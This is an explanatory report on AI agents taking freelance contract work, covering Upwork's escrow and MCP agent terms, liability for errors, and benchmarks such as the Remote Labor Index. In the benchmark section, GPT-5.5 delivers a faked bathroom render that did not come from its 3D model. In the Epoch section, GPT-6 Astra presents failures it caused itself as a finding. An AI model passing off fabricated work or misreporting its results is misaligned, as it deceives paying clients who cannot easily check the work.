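# AI agents taking contract work on freelance platforms and who answers for their output

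## How a freelance contract works and where an AI agent enters it

A freelance marketplace is a website where people and firms buy short pieces of work, such as translation, design or programming, from sellers they have usually never met. Upwork, one of the largest, had about 763,000 active clients in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. Upwork (2026) put the value of the work that went through the site in the third quarter at $914 million. The site matches clients with sellers, holds the client's money during the work and keeps a public record of ratings.

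AI agents have begun to take part in this trade. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that uses tools and accounts to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human direction at each step. It can search job listings, write a bid, do the work and deliver it, usually through an account that belongs to a person or firm, its operator. Marketplace rules developed around human sellers, and putting an agent in the seller's place raises the questions of what the client knows about who is doing the work, whether any person checks it before delivery, and who pays if it is wrong.

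### From job post to payment

A company that makes electric heaters might post a job on Upwork to have a heater's German safety manual translated into English for a fixed price of $400. Either an employee or an AI agent can write the post. In August 2026, Upwork opened a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI tools connect to outside services. Upwork told investors that agents can use the server to draft job posts or search for freelancers, and that freelancers can use it to send proposals, messages and finished work without leaving their AI tools. Upwork has written terms for agents that connect this way.

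Sellers then bid. A bid is a short text with a price, a delivery date and some reasons to choose the seller, and an agent can write one in seconds. But bidding requires an account, and marketplaces tie each account to a legal name, may ask for an identity document, and require the holder to accept the terms of service. An agent has no legal name or identity document, so a person or a registered firm must hold the account.

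The heater company picks a bidder and sends an offer, which becomes a contract when the bidder accepts. A click serves as the signature. Software can make that click, but the contract binds the account holder. Larger jobs are split into stages, or milestones. Upwork's *Understanding milestones on fixed price contracts* advises giving each milestone a clear deliverable (the finished work that the client receives), an estimated date and an agreed payment. Upwork charges the client as soon as the client sends the offer or funds a milestone, and keeps the money in escrow, an account neither side can draw from until the work is approved or the dispute over it ends.

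Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work* describes what happens when work is delivered. The freelancer, or an agent using a connected tool, submits the work, and the client has 14 days to approve it, ask for changes or request a refund. If the client asks for changes, the 14 days restart when the freelancer resubmits. If the client does nothing for 14 days, Upwork releases the money. This protects freelancers from clients who stop responding, but it also means that Upwork can release payment for an agent's translation without anyone having compared the English with the German.

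If the client asks for its money back, the seller has seven days to agree or open a dispute. The seller's position in that dispute depends partly on whether they followed Upwork's procedure. Upwork withholds its payment protection from sellers who start before the client has funded the milestone, deliver outside the submission page, or hand in work that does not match the agreed scope. An operator could lose this protection if its agent misread the brief. Once the client approves the work or the 14 days run out, there is a five-day security hold, and then the seller can withdraw the money to a bank account or payment service in somebody's name. After that, a client who finds a mistake has to try to get the money back from the seller.

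The last step is the client's rating, and an agent can write the request for feedback. The rating attaches to the account regardless of who or what did the job, so an operator with five years of good reviews for her own translations can have an agent do new jobs under the same account.

### Tool, delegate or job-seeker

Whether this is troubling depends on how much the agent does. A translator may use AI as a tool, running the manual through a model and correcting the result line by line. An operator may instead delegate the whole job: the agent reads the brief, translates the manual and delivers it, while the operator does little beyond collecting the fee. Or an agent may find and accept work without anyone telling it to.

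Freelancers commonly use AI as a tool. PYMNTS reported that in a survey Upwork described to analysts in August 2026, nearly half of freelancers said their most recent project involved AI, while only 16% of job posts mentioned it. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, attributed the gap to clients increasingly assuming that AI will be used. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) that 76% of freelancers on Fiverr, a rival marketplace, already use AI tools. A project that "involved AI" could mean building a chatbot or using AI to check an essay's spelling, and neither figure distinguishes freelancers who review AI output from those who forward it without reviewing it.

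Full delegation is much harder to count because the agent's work is submitted through the same account and button as a human's. An agent is undisclosed if the operator says nothing and the client believes it is dealing with a human. The closest measure of agent traffic on Upwork is the company's statement that the value of work started through its MCP server grew more than 150% from September to October 2026. That is a growth rate for a service then about two months old, and it covers all jobs started through the server, whether a human or an agent did them.

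An Upwork test of agents on real jobs gives some hints about where delegation is practical. Upwork chose only fixed-price contracts with a single milestone and a clearly defined scope, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. It excluded open-ended and complex work, which it described as the vast majority of work on the platform, because it believed the agents had no reasonable chance of completing it. The agents were deliberately basic, with no web search or extra tools, so Upwork set these limits for weaker systems than an operator could use today. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, measures how often current agents do freelance work well enough to be paid.

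The public evidence of agents finding and taking work unprompted consists of isolated cases. Such agents seem rare, though one that drew no attention to itself and delivered on time would leave little trace.

AI agents also try to hire people. In April 2026, Brown told the news site Semafor that Upwork sees agents "trying to hire humans to get work done", in small numbers and badly, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Agents Are Posting Job Ads on Upwork* (2026). By November, Upwork was selling a service for this, which connects agents or clients to freelancers who are online and ready to start. The website RentAHuman exists only so that agents can hire people. Its agents pay for errands such as checking that a shop's address is real, and more than 776,000 people have signed up by the site's own count, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. That figure doesn't show how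 many of them have found work or earned anything. Payments on the site still go through ordinary cards and bank transfers.

### Who can be made to pay

Suppose the German manual specifies 100 centimetres between the heater and the nearest curtain, but the English version specifies 10. Five parties have a stake in the error. The client is the heater company, the operator is the account holder who set the software to work, and the platform is Upwork. The developer is the company that makes the AI model or agent software the operator used. The injured third party is a customer who follows the English manual and burns an arm putting out the curtain fire.

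The AI agent is missing from that list because it is not an agent in the legal sense. In law, an agent is a person or corporation that agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. What the agent does within its authority binds the principal. Software cannot agree to anything in this sense, own anything or be sued. JURIST's commentator argues that when an AI agent makes a deal, the contract has to belong to somebody else: the developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform. It is harder to tell which on a site like RentAHuman, which presents the agent as the party doing the hiring. On an ordinary marketplace, the account usually identifies the operator as the seller. American federal law on electronic signatures allows "electronic agents" to form contracts, provided that their acts are legally attributable to the person to be bound, so an operator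 is unlikely to escape a contract by arguing that the software accepted the job.

The client's most natural claim is for breach of contract. The operator promised a usable translation and didn't supply one, so it owes the client a refund, the cost of a new translation or, in some cases, further losses that both sides could have foreseen, such as the cost of reprinting the manual. The client doesn't always have to prove carelessness, but many service contracts promise only reasonable skill and care, so the wording matters. The contract may also limit the claim through a liability cap, which restricts how much one side can be made to pay the other, or an indemnity, which shifts losses or legal costs from one party to another. Some contracts send disputes to private arbitration, which New York City's model freelance contract warns may be inconvenient and expensive for freelancers, and it is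 unlikely to be cheaper for a client seeking $400. A contract also generally binds only the parties who made it, and the customer with the burned arm has no contract with the translator, nor does the heater company have one with the developer.

Someone who has no contract with the defendant can still sue for negligence, but must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a kind the law compensates. When an AI agent did the work, the careless party is a person or a firm, such as the operator who delivered a safety manual without reading it or the heater company that printed it without reading it. A defendant may argue that nobody could have predicted what the software would do. JURIST's commentator takes this argument seriously, because an agent with a broad goal can issue a specific instruction that its operator never wrote, reviewed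 or foresaw. The argument has some force when an agent splits a project into errands and one of them turns out to be criminal. It has very little when a translation contains a wrong number, because people proofread to catch such errors. The larger obstacle for clients is that courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from personal injury or property damage. The burned customer therefore has a good claim, but a heater company that has lost only sales will mostly have to rely on its contract.

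Under product liability, a producer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it was not careless. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Wrong safety instructions can make a heater defective even if the heater itself is well made, so the customer may find it easiest to claim against the heater company, which can then try to recover the money from the operator under their contract. The developer is harder to hold liable because it has long been uncertain whether software counts as a product, though a new European Union directive settles the question for its member states. Product liability also mainly covers injury and damaged property, so it does not help a client whose only complaint is a useless file.

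### The market in late 2026

On November 10, 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study of freelance demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* summarizes the result as shifting demand, new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that the study found fixed-price budgets about 52% higher for AI-related posts than for other posts in the same line of work and the same month, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts for AI-related work also ran to about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. The AI-related jobs are probably bigger rather than better paid, although the samples differ and the study establishes associations, not causes.

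Demand for cheap freelance work is falling. Upwork had earlier identified about a tenth of its volume as especially exposed to automation, and Brown said in August that this part was shrinking faster than the company had expected. 虎嗅网 reports that entry-level Upwork jobs fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. Upwork (2026) counted 90% more new contracts for generative AI work than a year before, with earnings per contract down 13%. Some of the remaining human work is finishing AI-written code or improving machine translations.

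A client who used to pay for a product description may now get one from ChatGPT and never post the job. That alone would produce the same decline, so none of this proves that agents are winning the lost jobs.

For a working paper, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that in the job categories most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7%. Profiles, credentials and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while price became slightly more useful. The shift is modest, but a good rating is the main thing a seller on these sites stands to lose by delivering bad work. If clients give ratings less weight, that penalty weakens in the categories where an operator can most easily delegate the job to an agent. Few clients will go to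 court over a $400 translation, so their main protection on a job that size is the money in escrow, and they have 14 days to review the work.

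## The Remote Labor Index: how often an agent's work is good enough to be paid for

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an AI agent for programming, with a video of it doing a job from Upwork. The client wanted to use an existing model that spots road damage in photographs, and had asked for instructions for running it on a rented Amazon server. The programmer Carl Brown went through the video on YouTube and pointed out that Devin never wrote the instructions. Devin had run the model on some sample pictures instead, and some of the bugs it fixed were in code it had written itself. Devin's performance in 2024 doesn't show how well current agents work, but Brown's complaint still applies to any agent that sells its work, because it has to deliver what the client ordered.

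The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects to test how often an AI agent's work is good enough to be paid for. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human judges rate the agent's deliverable at least as good as a paid professional's.

### How the test works

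Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past freelance work to build the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*. They started from Upwork's 64 categories, dropped those unsuited to a standard test, and posted a job in each of the rest. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and paid them about $41 for each past project. The team collected 550 projects this way, added a few from elsewhere with their makers' permission, and cut the collection to 240.

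Each project consists of a brief, input files and the deliverable that a professional made from them, which in most cases a client had paid for. The projects include two Halloween advertisements for Facebook, five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, and a browser game in which falling objects merge. The professionals reported a mean working time of 28.9 hours and a mean price of $632.60, but a few large projects raise both means. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200, and the most expensive project cost $22,500.

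The agent gets the brief, the input files, and a list of the file types that the judges' software can display. In the 2025 tests, the prompt included instructions to create the deliverables and package them for download, as well as the line "Do not ask any questions."

Three judges then grade the agent's deliverable against the professional's, as a reasonable client would, and the majority decides. The lowest of the three grades is for work the client would refuse, the middle for work that satisfies the brief as well as the professional's did, and the highest for work that is better than the professional's. The top two grades count as success. The professional's version sets the standard even where it has small flaws, so an agent isn't penalized for omitting a minor item that the professional also omitted.

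The judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison and agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Successes were so rare in 2025 that Mazeika and colleagues could recheck every one. Two team members also checked a random sample of 50 projects for good work that the judges had wrongly failed, and found none.

The 240 projects are a skewed sample of freelance work. The team left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those jobs, and this exclusion makes agents look worse than they would on Upwork as a whole. The team also left out work that depends on talking to the client or working in a team, which probably makes agents look better. Translation stayed in, but video, 3D modeling, graphic design and audio dominate the collection, so the automation rate is a poor guide to how an agent would do on a blog post.

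### From 2.5% to about 16%

In the first round, the best agent was Manus, a general-purpose system from a Chinese-founded start-up, which produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. The best published score then rose slowly to 4.17% before rising sharply in July 2026. The rates below come from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the project counts are those rates multiplied by 240.

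| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (first round, 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

Better models account for only part of this rise, because the test conditions changed as well. In 2025 the agents could spend at most $30 on computing per project, and one of the standard setups stopped them after an hour by default. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in the July round each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where the task needed one, and a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose developer charges more for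 the same amount of text. A second AI agent checked each deliverable against the brief and sent it back for changes until the work passed or the money ran out.

An operator today could put together something similar, so the July figures are the fairer measure of what a client might receive, but they are less reliable for judging how much the models themselves improved in eight months. Newer models do not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, half of what Manus had scored in the first round.

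Fable 5 has two published scores. The first was 16.1%, which Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* on July 6. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That score means 35 projects succeeded. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 of the missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of every other model. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs now both give 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240. Most likely, the judges later scored the remaining projects and passed three of them.

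Fable 5 was still the newest model on the leaderboard in late July. Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) and Gemini 4 (Google) have come out since, and none has a known score. The best result was rising fast, so the agents an operator could use in December 2026 would probably score higher than 15.8%.

### How the work fails

Mazeika and colleagues categorized the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations in the first round. Poor quality was the most common problem, affecting 45.6% of deliverables. Another 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% contained corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent between files. One deliverable could have several faults. The judges saw an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes, drawings made of basic geometric shapes, and a house whose appearance changed between views.

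A client would notice most of those within a minute. The faults in the July deliverables are harder to see. One brief asked for a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looks convincing at first, but the prongs that hold the stone are crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's deliverables as examples and judged that none would pass as finished work.

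A job's length does little to predict whether an agent will fail at it. On coding tasks, agents tend to do worse the longer the work takes a human, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on Remote Labor Index projects. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. They still fail at transcribing music or testing a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. An operator who takes only small jobs to be safe may therefore gain nothing, and would do better to choose by type of work. Even the weak agents of 2025 matched professionals on some jobs, such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

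### The bathroom that was never modeled

In one of the architecture projects, the client had a scanned floor plan of an apartment, some photographs and a few measurements. The client wanted a clean plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The longer version of the brief also requires the 3D model, in a format other software can open.

Such a picture is called a render. A designer builds a 3D model of the room, with walls, fixtures and materials at their real sizes, and software calculates how the model would look from a chosen spot. The client can rely on the picture because it comes from the measurements. If the sink appears to fit beside the door, it fits in the model too, and a builder can take the dimensions from there.

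GPT-5.5 delivered a misshapen 3D model of a bathroom with no surface materials, along with an attractive picture that did not come from that model. It had made the picture with an image generator, which can produce a plausible bathroom from a description without using the room's dimensions. The Center for AI Safety calls the render faked. It is unclear from the files whether GPT-5.5 was in any sense trying to deceive, but either way, a client who looked only at the picture would approve a room that nobody had designed. The critic agent did not prevent this, either because it missed the substitution or because the budget ran out before GPT-5.5 had fixed it.

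Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI agent as the judge. This judge opens the tested agent's deliverable and the professional's in the proper applications, inspects both and decides whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The team adjusted the judge's strictness until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human judges' 3.3%, then ran it on two models not used in the adjustment.

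The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.25%. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for following progress, but its individual approvals are unreliable. Even if it passed every project that humans passed, about two thirds of its approvals for GPT-5.5 and more than half of those for Opus 4.8 were wrong.

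The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging this kind of work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the fake render, a judge has to open the 3D file, rotate the model and compare its geometry with the picture, and agents are still weak at using 3D software. Adjusting the judge on older AI models may have hidden the problem, since their failures were often easy to see.

A client on a freelance site is in a worse position than either kind of judge because the client has no professional version to compare the work with. The client can ask for the working files in the brief and open them before approving the work, to look at a bathroom model from the same angle as the picture, or to check whether a spreadsheet's totals are formulas or typed numbers. But many clients hire a freelancer because they can't use the software or read the language, and they would need to pay someone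 else to look. Asking a chatbot whether the work is good enough is cheaper, but the automated judge was a more careful version of that. A client who approves the picture and discovers the problem later has to rely on the remedies for defective work, which are slower than refusing to release the escrow.

### What an agent earns on a $600 job

The benchmark's figures allow a rough calculation of whether an operator could make money by letting an agent do whole jobs. The 240 projects are worth $143,991 together, or about $600 each. (The mean of $632.60 covers only the projects with a known price.) If Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of them and the client pays in full for each success and nothing for a failure, the expected revenue from one attempt is:

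0.158 × $600 ≈ $95

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per attempt. An operator who spent all of it would need a little over six attempts for each success, and would spend about $950 on computing to earn $600, an average loss of about $55 per attempt. At that cost, the agent would have to succeed on 25% of jobs to break even. Opus 4.8 would almost break even, with about $50 in expected revenue per attempt against a budget of $50, and GPT-5.5 would lose money, with $37.50 against the same budget.

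These results depend heavily on the assumptions, especially that an attempt uses the whole budget. The Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that most projects would finish below them, and in 2025 the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, under a limit of $30. If Fable 5 typically spent $60, the same operator would make $35 per attempt before other costs. Computing also tends to get cheaper.

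The $95 estimate also depends on the agent succeeding as often on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. In the first round, Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, because it succeeded mostly on cheap jobs. If the same were true of Fable 5, its expected revenue would be closer to $45.

The calculation also assumes that the operator wins every job at the price a human charged, though a seller using an agent would probably have to bid lower. The benchmark starts after the contract is won. In separate work, researchers use simulated markets to study how agents compete for contracts. The calculation also leaves out Upwork's fee and the operator's time. Checking each deliverable for 20 minutes before sending it would add from a few dollars to a few tens of dollars per attempt, depending on who does the checking.

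An operator who bids only on logos, sound editing and data charts, however, might do far better than 15.8%. If the job post includes the files, the operator could also run the agent first and bid only if the result is good.

Who bears the loss from a failed attempt depends on who notices the failure. If the operator checks the work and throws out the bad attempts, the operator loses at most $150 in computing and may miss the deadline. If the operator forwards everything and the client rejects the bad work, the operator still loses the computing cost, and the client loses the time spent inspecting the work and has to start again with someone else. If the client doesn't look, or is misled by a picture, the operator collects the escrow and profits from the failure, and the client has paid $600 for something useless. The model's developer charges for the computing in every case.

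A careless operator can turn a losing business into a profitable one if clients pay for bad work without noticing its flaws. At $150 an attempt, the business breaks even when clients pay for 25% of deliverables. Only 15.8% of the agent's deliverables are good enough to be paid for, so the operator breaks even if clients also pay for about one in nine of the bad ones. Bad reviews are supposed to deter this, but an operator may not care much about a new account's reputation.

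The benchmark's estimate of savings, which Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation, does not count failed attempts. It measures how much the cost of completing all 240 projects falls when each is done by the cheapest method that works. Where every agent fails, the formula uses the human's price. A real client who tried an agent first would pay for the failed attempt as well as the human's work, and would spend time finding out that the agent had failed.

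### Questions, comments and a second try

The main objection to using the Remote Labor Index as a guide to freelance work is that real jobs involve conversation. Freelancers ask about unclear briefs, and clients ask for changes to drafts they don't like. The benchmark allows neither, so an agent that delivers a good video in the wrong format fails, even though one message might have fixed the problem.

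The Remote Labor Index is too harsh in some cases and too lenient in others. Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects whose brief and files contained everything needed to finish the job, and asked the freelancers for any missing material. Real job posts are often much vaguer, and an agent that guesses where a human would ask could do worse on them than its automation rate suggests.

In the Upwork study described earlier, published in November 2025, basic agents attempted only simple, clearly defined jobs. When human experts reviewed the agents' failed work and told them what to fix, the completion rate rose by as much as 70%. Upwork makes its money from human freelancers, so it has an interest in showing that agents need them. But the result is plausible, and it fits the Center for AI Safety's experience that agents overrate their own work and do better when a critic challenges them.

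However, the comments in Upwork's study came from experts. A client who can explain exactly what is wrong with a 3D model may not need to hire anyone. If the operator supplies the expert instead, the expert's pay has to come out of the fee, and a $200 fee can't cover much of an expert's time. The arrangement then looks more like a freelancer using AI as a tool than an agent taking contract work.

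Some work is also too flawed to fix with comments. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an early test by the research organization Epoch AI, which used tasks from the job of one of its researchers, Anson Ho. One task was to analyze some data and write a publishable article, and a first try could include two rounds of staff comments. Claude Opus 4.5's article looked acceptable on the surface but had so many problems of style and fact that Ho would have preferred to rewrite it from scratch.

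Epoch AI has since repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with newer models than any on the Remote Labor Index. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks from the organization's normal work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, but only one attempt and no human help. Staff graded the results against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

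Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, set their text limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A client who had ordered that experiment would have received a well-written report with a false conclusion, which is harder to spot than a corrupted file.

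*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for those two models and four others. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees.

Epoch AI's standard is probably stricter than many clients', and the organization had removed one easy chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Eleven tasks at a single research organization are also weak evidence about logo design or sound editing. But the test shows why an agent with a high score for partial success may still earn nothing on a fixed-price job. Hong, Burnham and Bye note that all the October deliverables would have been sent back for revision or refused if an employee had handed them in. Work that meets 65% of the requirements can still be useful to a skilled person who finds and fixes the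 other 35% before the client sees it.

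## Upwork: from a ban on bots to terms for connected agents

Upwork has let freelancers use AI in their work for years, while banning most software that operates the website for them. Upwork's *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023) listed completing client work among the accepted uses of generative AI. It suggested but did not require a final human review, and it reminded freelancers that a client may restrict such tools. A freelancer who let a model write a whole translation in 2023 probably broke no rule, as long as the client had not forbidden it and a person found the job and delivered the file.

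### The ban on bots and the rule on passing off AI work

Upwork defines a bot as any script, program, browser extension or outside service that automatically sends requests to the site, collects data from it, or acts faster or more often than a human could. An extension that refreshes a page on a timer or a tool that watches for new jobs can trigger enforcement, even if the user means no harm. The penalty is a warning, a temporary restriction or a permanent block, depending on how serious the case is and whether Upwork has warned the user before.

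Upwork's ban on bots has no exception for productivity tools, but users can apply for an API key, which gives their software an approved way to access the site. Upwork reviews the account and the proposed use before granting one. Even with a key, the software may not spam clients with proposals or scrape data.

An AI agent that logs in through a browser and clicks through the site is a bot under this definition, even if it clicks slowly, because it sends requests automatically. But the ban doesn't cover an agent that never accesses the site. An operator can download the heater company's German manual, give it to an agent, and upload the English version by hand.

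A change to Upwork's terms that took effect on September 10, 2025 addresses part of that gap. According to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, freelancers may not present AI-generated content as their own original work, "particularly if" the contract rules out AI or the content infringes someone's rights. The update also added rules against academic ghost-writing and misleading deepfakes.

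The word "particularly" leaves the most common case unclear. A translator who promises to translate every line herself and then delivers an agent's translation has plainly misrepresented her work. If she promises nothing and the client doesn't ask, she may not have misrepresented it. A client who cares whether an agent does the work should say so in the contract, and can then cite that term in a dispute.

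### Opening the site to agents

By 2026, Upwork had seen agents trying to log in on their users' behalf to look for people to hire, according to Peter Sanborn, the company's chief business officer. This violated the bot rules, but Upwork also took it as a sign of demand.

PromptArmor's *Upwork Connector Risk*, a security company's listing from before Upwork's wider launch in August 2026, describes the first official connector. It worked with Claude and had three tools, all for clients, which searched for freelancers, displayed a profile and prepared a job post. On June 30, 2026, Upwork issued terms for a broader, invitation-only test in which users could connect outside AI agents to their accounts through MCP. On August 10 it opened the MCP server to every client and freelancer at no extra charge. In its launch notice, Upwork (2026) said that Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and any other product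 that supports MCP could connect.

Upwork still bans bots, so an agent that is allowed to connect through the server can be prohibited from using the site through a browser. The server lets Upwork control which actions the agent can take and link each action to an account.

### Read, draft and confirm, or finish it yourself

The terms for the summer test divide an agent's actions into three classes. The examples below come from summaries of those terms and from Upwork's current instructions for Claude.

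| Class | For a freelancer | For a client | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Search job posts | Look through proposals | Nothing |
| Draft and confirm | Send a proposal | Publish a job post | Approve the draft |
| Binding | Accept an offer | Put money in escrow | Log in to Upwork and do it there |

Published summaries differ on the middle row, even among entries on the same text from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. In ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service* (2026), proposals, messages and job posts all need the user's confirmation. In another entry, ConductAtlas' *Upwork Privacy Policy* (2026), agents can draft them "without per-action confirmation". A model rewrote the first entry in October, and ConductAtlas' summary now applies that phrase to the whole draft-and-confirm class. The summary carries a notice that no person has read it.

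The summaries probably treat two steps as one. An agent may write any number of drafts without asking, but the user must approve a draft before it goes to anyone. That matches Upwork's help page for Claude, which says most actions appear as a draft that the user approves "before anything is sent or published". Rohit Singh, a company founder quoted in Upwork's launch notice, likewise says that "every action that changes anything is previewed and requires my explicit confirmation". Upwork chose that testimonial, but it describes how the product works, so other users can easily check it.

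One weakness is that users give approval inside the AI tool, and some of these tools let them approve a type of action once and not be asked again. Upwork doesn't explain on its help page whether its server would detect this. An operator may therefore be able to let an agent send proposals all night without anyone reviewing them, although Upwork's rule against spamming proposals would limit the number.

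Binding actions are better protected because the user has to leave the AI tool. When a client's offer arrives, Claude can show its terms, decline it or ask for changes, but the freelancer must follow a link to upwork.com to accept it. Users must also go to the site to fund a milestone, approve a milestone payment or change an hourly contract's weekly limit. An agent could complete these steps only by taking over the user's browser, in which case it would again count as a bot.

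A July 20 change to Upwork's terms makes accepting an offer more important. Under the revised terms, a contract binds when either party accepts an offer through the site, ConductAtlas reports. Freelancers can make offers as well as receive them. A client's agent and a freelancer's agent could therefore find each other, exchange messages and work out a price and schedule, each with its user's approval, but neither agent could accept the resulting offer. The person who accepts it should read it as a contract, because Upwork does not ask for confirmation later.

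### Submitting the finished work

The launch notice lists submitting completed milestone work among the things a freelancer's agent can do. Upwork doesn't treat this as a binding action, even though it is a claim for payment. According to the help page, Claude can submit the work with a note and files for the client to review, and submission isn't on the list of steps that users must finish on upwork.com. Like proposals and messages, submission seems to be something the agent prepares and the user confirms.

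Submission starts the 14-day countdown to automatic payment. Upwork requires a logged-in person to approve a milestone payment, but the automatic payment needs no approval. The operator's confirmation can therefore be the only human decision between the agent's output and the payment.

That confirmation concerns whether to send the file, and Upwork doesn't require the operator to open it first. Someone who knows no German can approve the heater manual in two seconds. The misshapen bathroom that GPT-5.5 produced for the Remote Labor Index would also have passed if the operator had looked only at the picture.

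Moving submission to the binding class would be easy and would at least force the operator to visit the contract page, but it would not make anyone read the translation. Requiring a declaration that a named person had checked the work would do more, since a false declaration would be a clear breach, but it would also slow down freelancers who use an agent only to upload files they made themselves.

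### Who answers for the agent

Under the terms of the test, users are responsible for everything a connected agent does, including breaking Upwork's rules, as if they had done it themselves. ConductAtlas reads this as covering even actions that the user should have confirmed but didn't. On that reading, an operator could lose the account over a message they never approved.

The terms also require a standard label on anything the agent writes that other users will see. According to ConductAtlas, this covers proposals, messages, job posts and invitations. The user may not remove or obscure the label, or misrepresent the agent's role.

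The list does not include the finished work. A client might see a label on the proposal but not on the translation, and have to guess whether the agent produced both. The label also does not cover text that an operator copies from a chatbot and pastes into Upwork by hand, because no connected agent sent it. The label is therefore most useful when operators are honest enough to use the official connection. Other marketplaces have their own disclosure rules, and some laws add to them.

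According to ConductAtlas, users own what their agents write, just as they own text they write themselves, but they also give Upwork a permanent licence to use it. The clause in ConductAtlas' *MCP Beta Outputs License to Upwork* allows Upwork to "benchmark, train, tune, or evaluate" its own AI systems on these outputs.

It is less clear what operators pay for. According to the ConductAtlas entries, Upwork charges for an agent's actions even if the user rejects the draft. That seems to conflict with the help page, which describes Claude showing the cost of a proposal before submitting it. Perhaps the clause means only that an agent's proposal costs as much as one typed by hand, and the entries misstate it.

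Upwork accepts little liability itself. ConductAtlas' *MCP Beta user liability capped at $10* quotes a clause that limits the company's total liability "to you" for anything related to the test to $10. "You" is the person who accepted the terms and connected the agent. If a fault in Upwork's server made an agent send 200 unwanted proposals, its operator could recover at most $10. If the heater company never joined the test, it has not agreed to that limit.

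The general terms would apply to the heater company instead, and they are not much more generous. According to ConductAtlas, they cap Upwork's liability at $2,500 or the fees it retained in the preceding six months, whichever is less. Freelancers pay Upwork a fee of 0 to 15% of each contract, according to Dubey (2026) in *Upwork Alternative*, which promotes software for building rival marketplaces but takes its figures from Upwork's help pages. Clients pay 3 or 5% on the basic plan and 8 or 10% on the Business Plus plan, according to Upwork's price list (2026).

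On the $400 translation, a basic-plan client pays a fee of at most $20 and the freelancer pays at most $60. If the heater company had bought nothing else in six months, and if the cap counts both fees, it could get at most about $80 from Upwork. At those rates, a client would need to spend at least $12,500 in six months before the $2,500 figure applied.

The company may not get even that. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Broad Exclusion*, users agree not to hold Upwork responsible for "any damages or losses" connected with the terms, including losses from using the site. The cap matters if a court or arbitrator refuses to apply that exclusion in full.

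Users must indemnify Upwork for losses and legal costs from claims that arise from "your or your agents' use of the Services", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Broad User Indemnification Obligation*. If the customer with the burned arm sued Upwork as well as the heater company, Upwork could require the translator who ran the agent to pay its legal costs.

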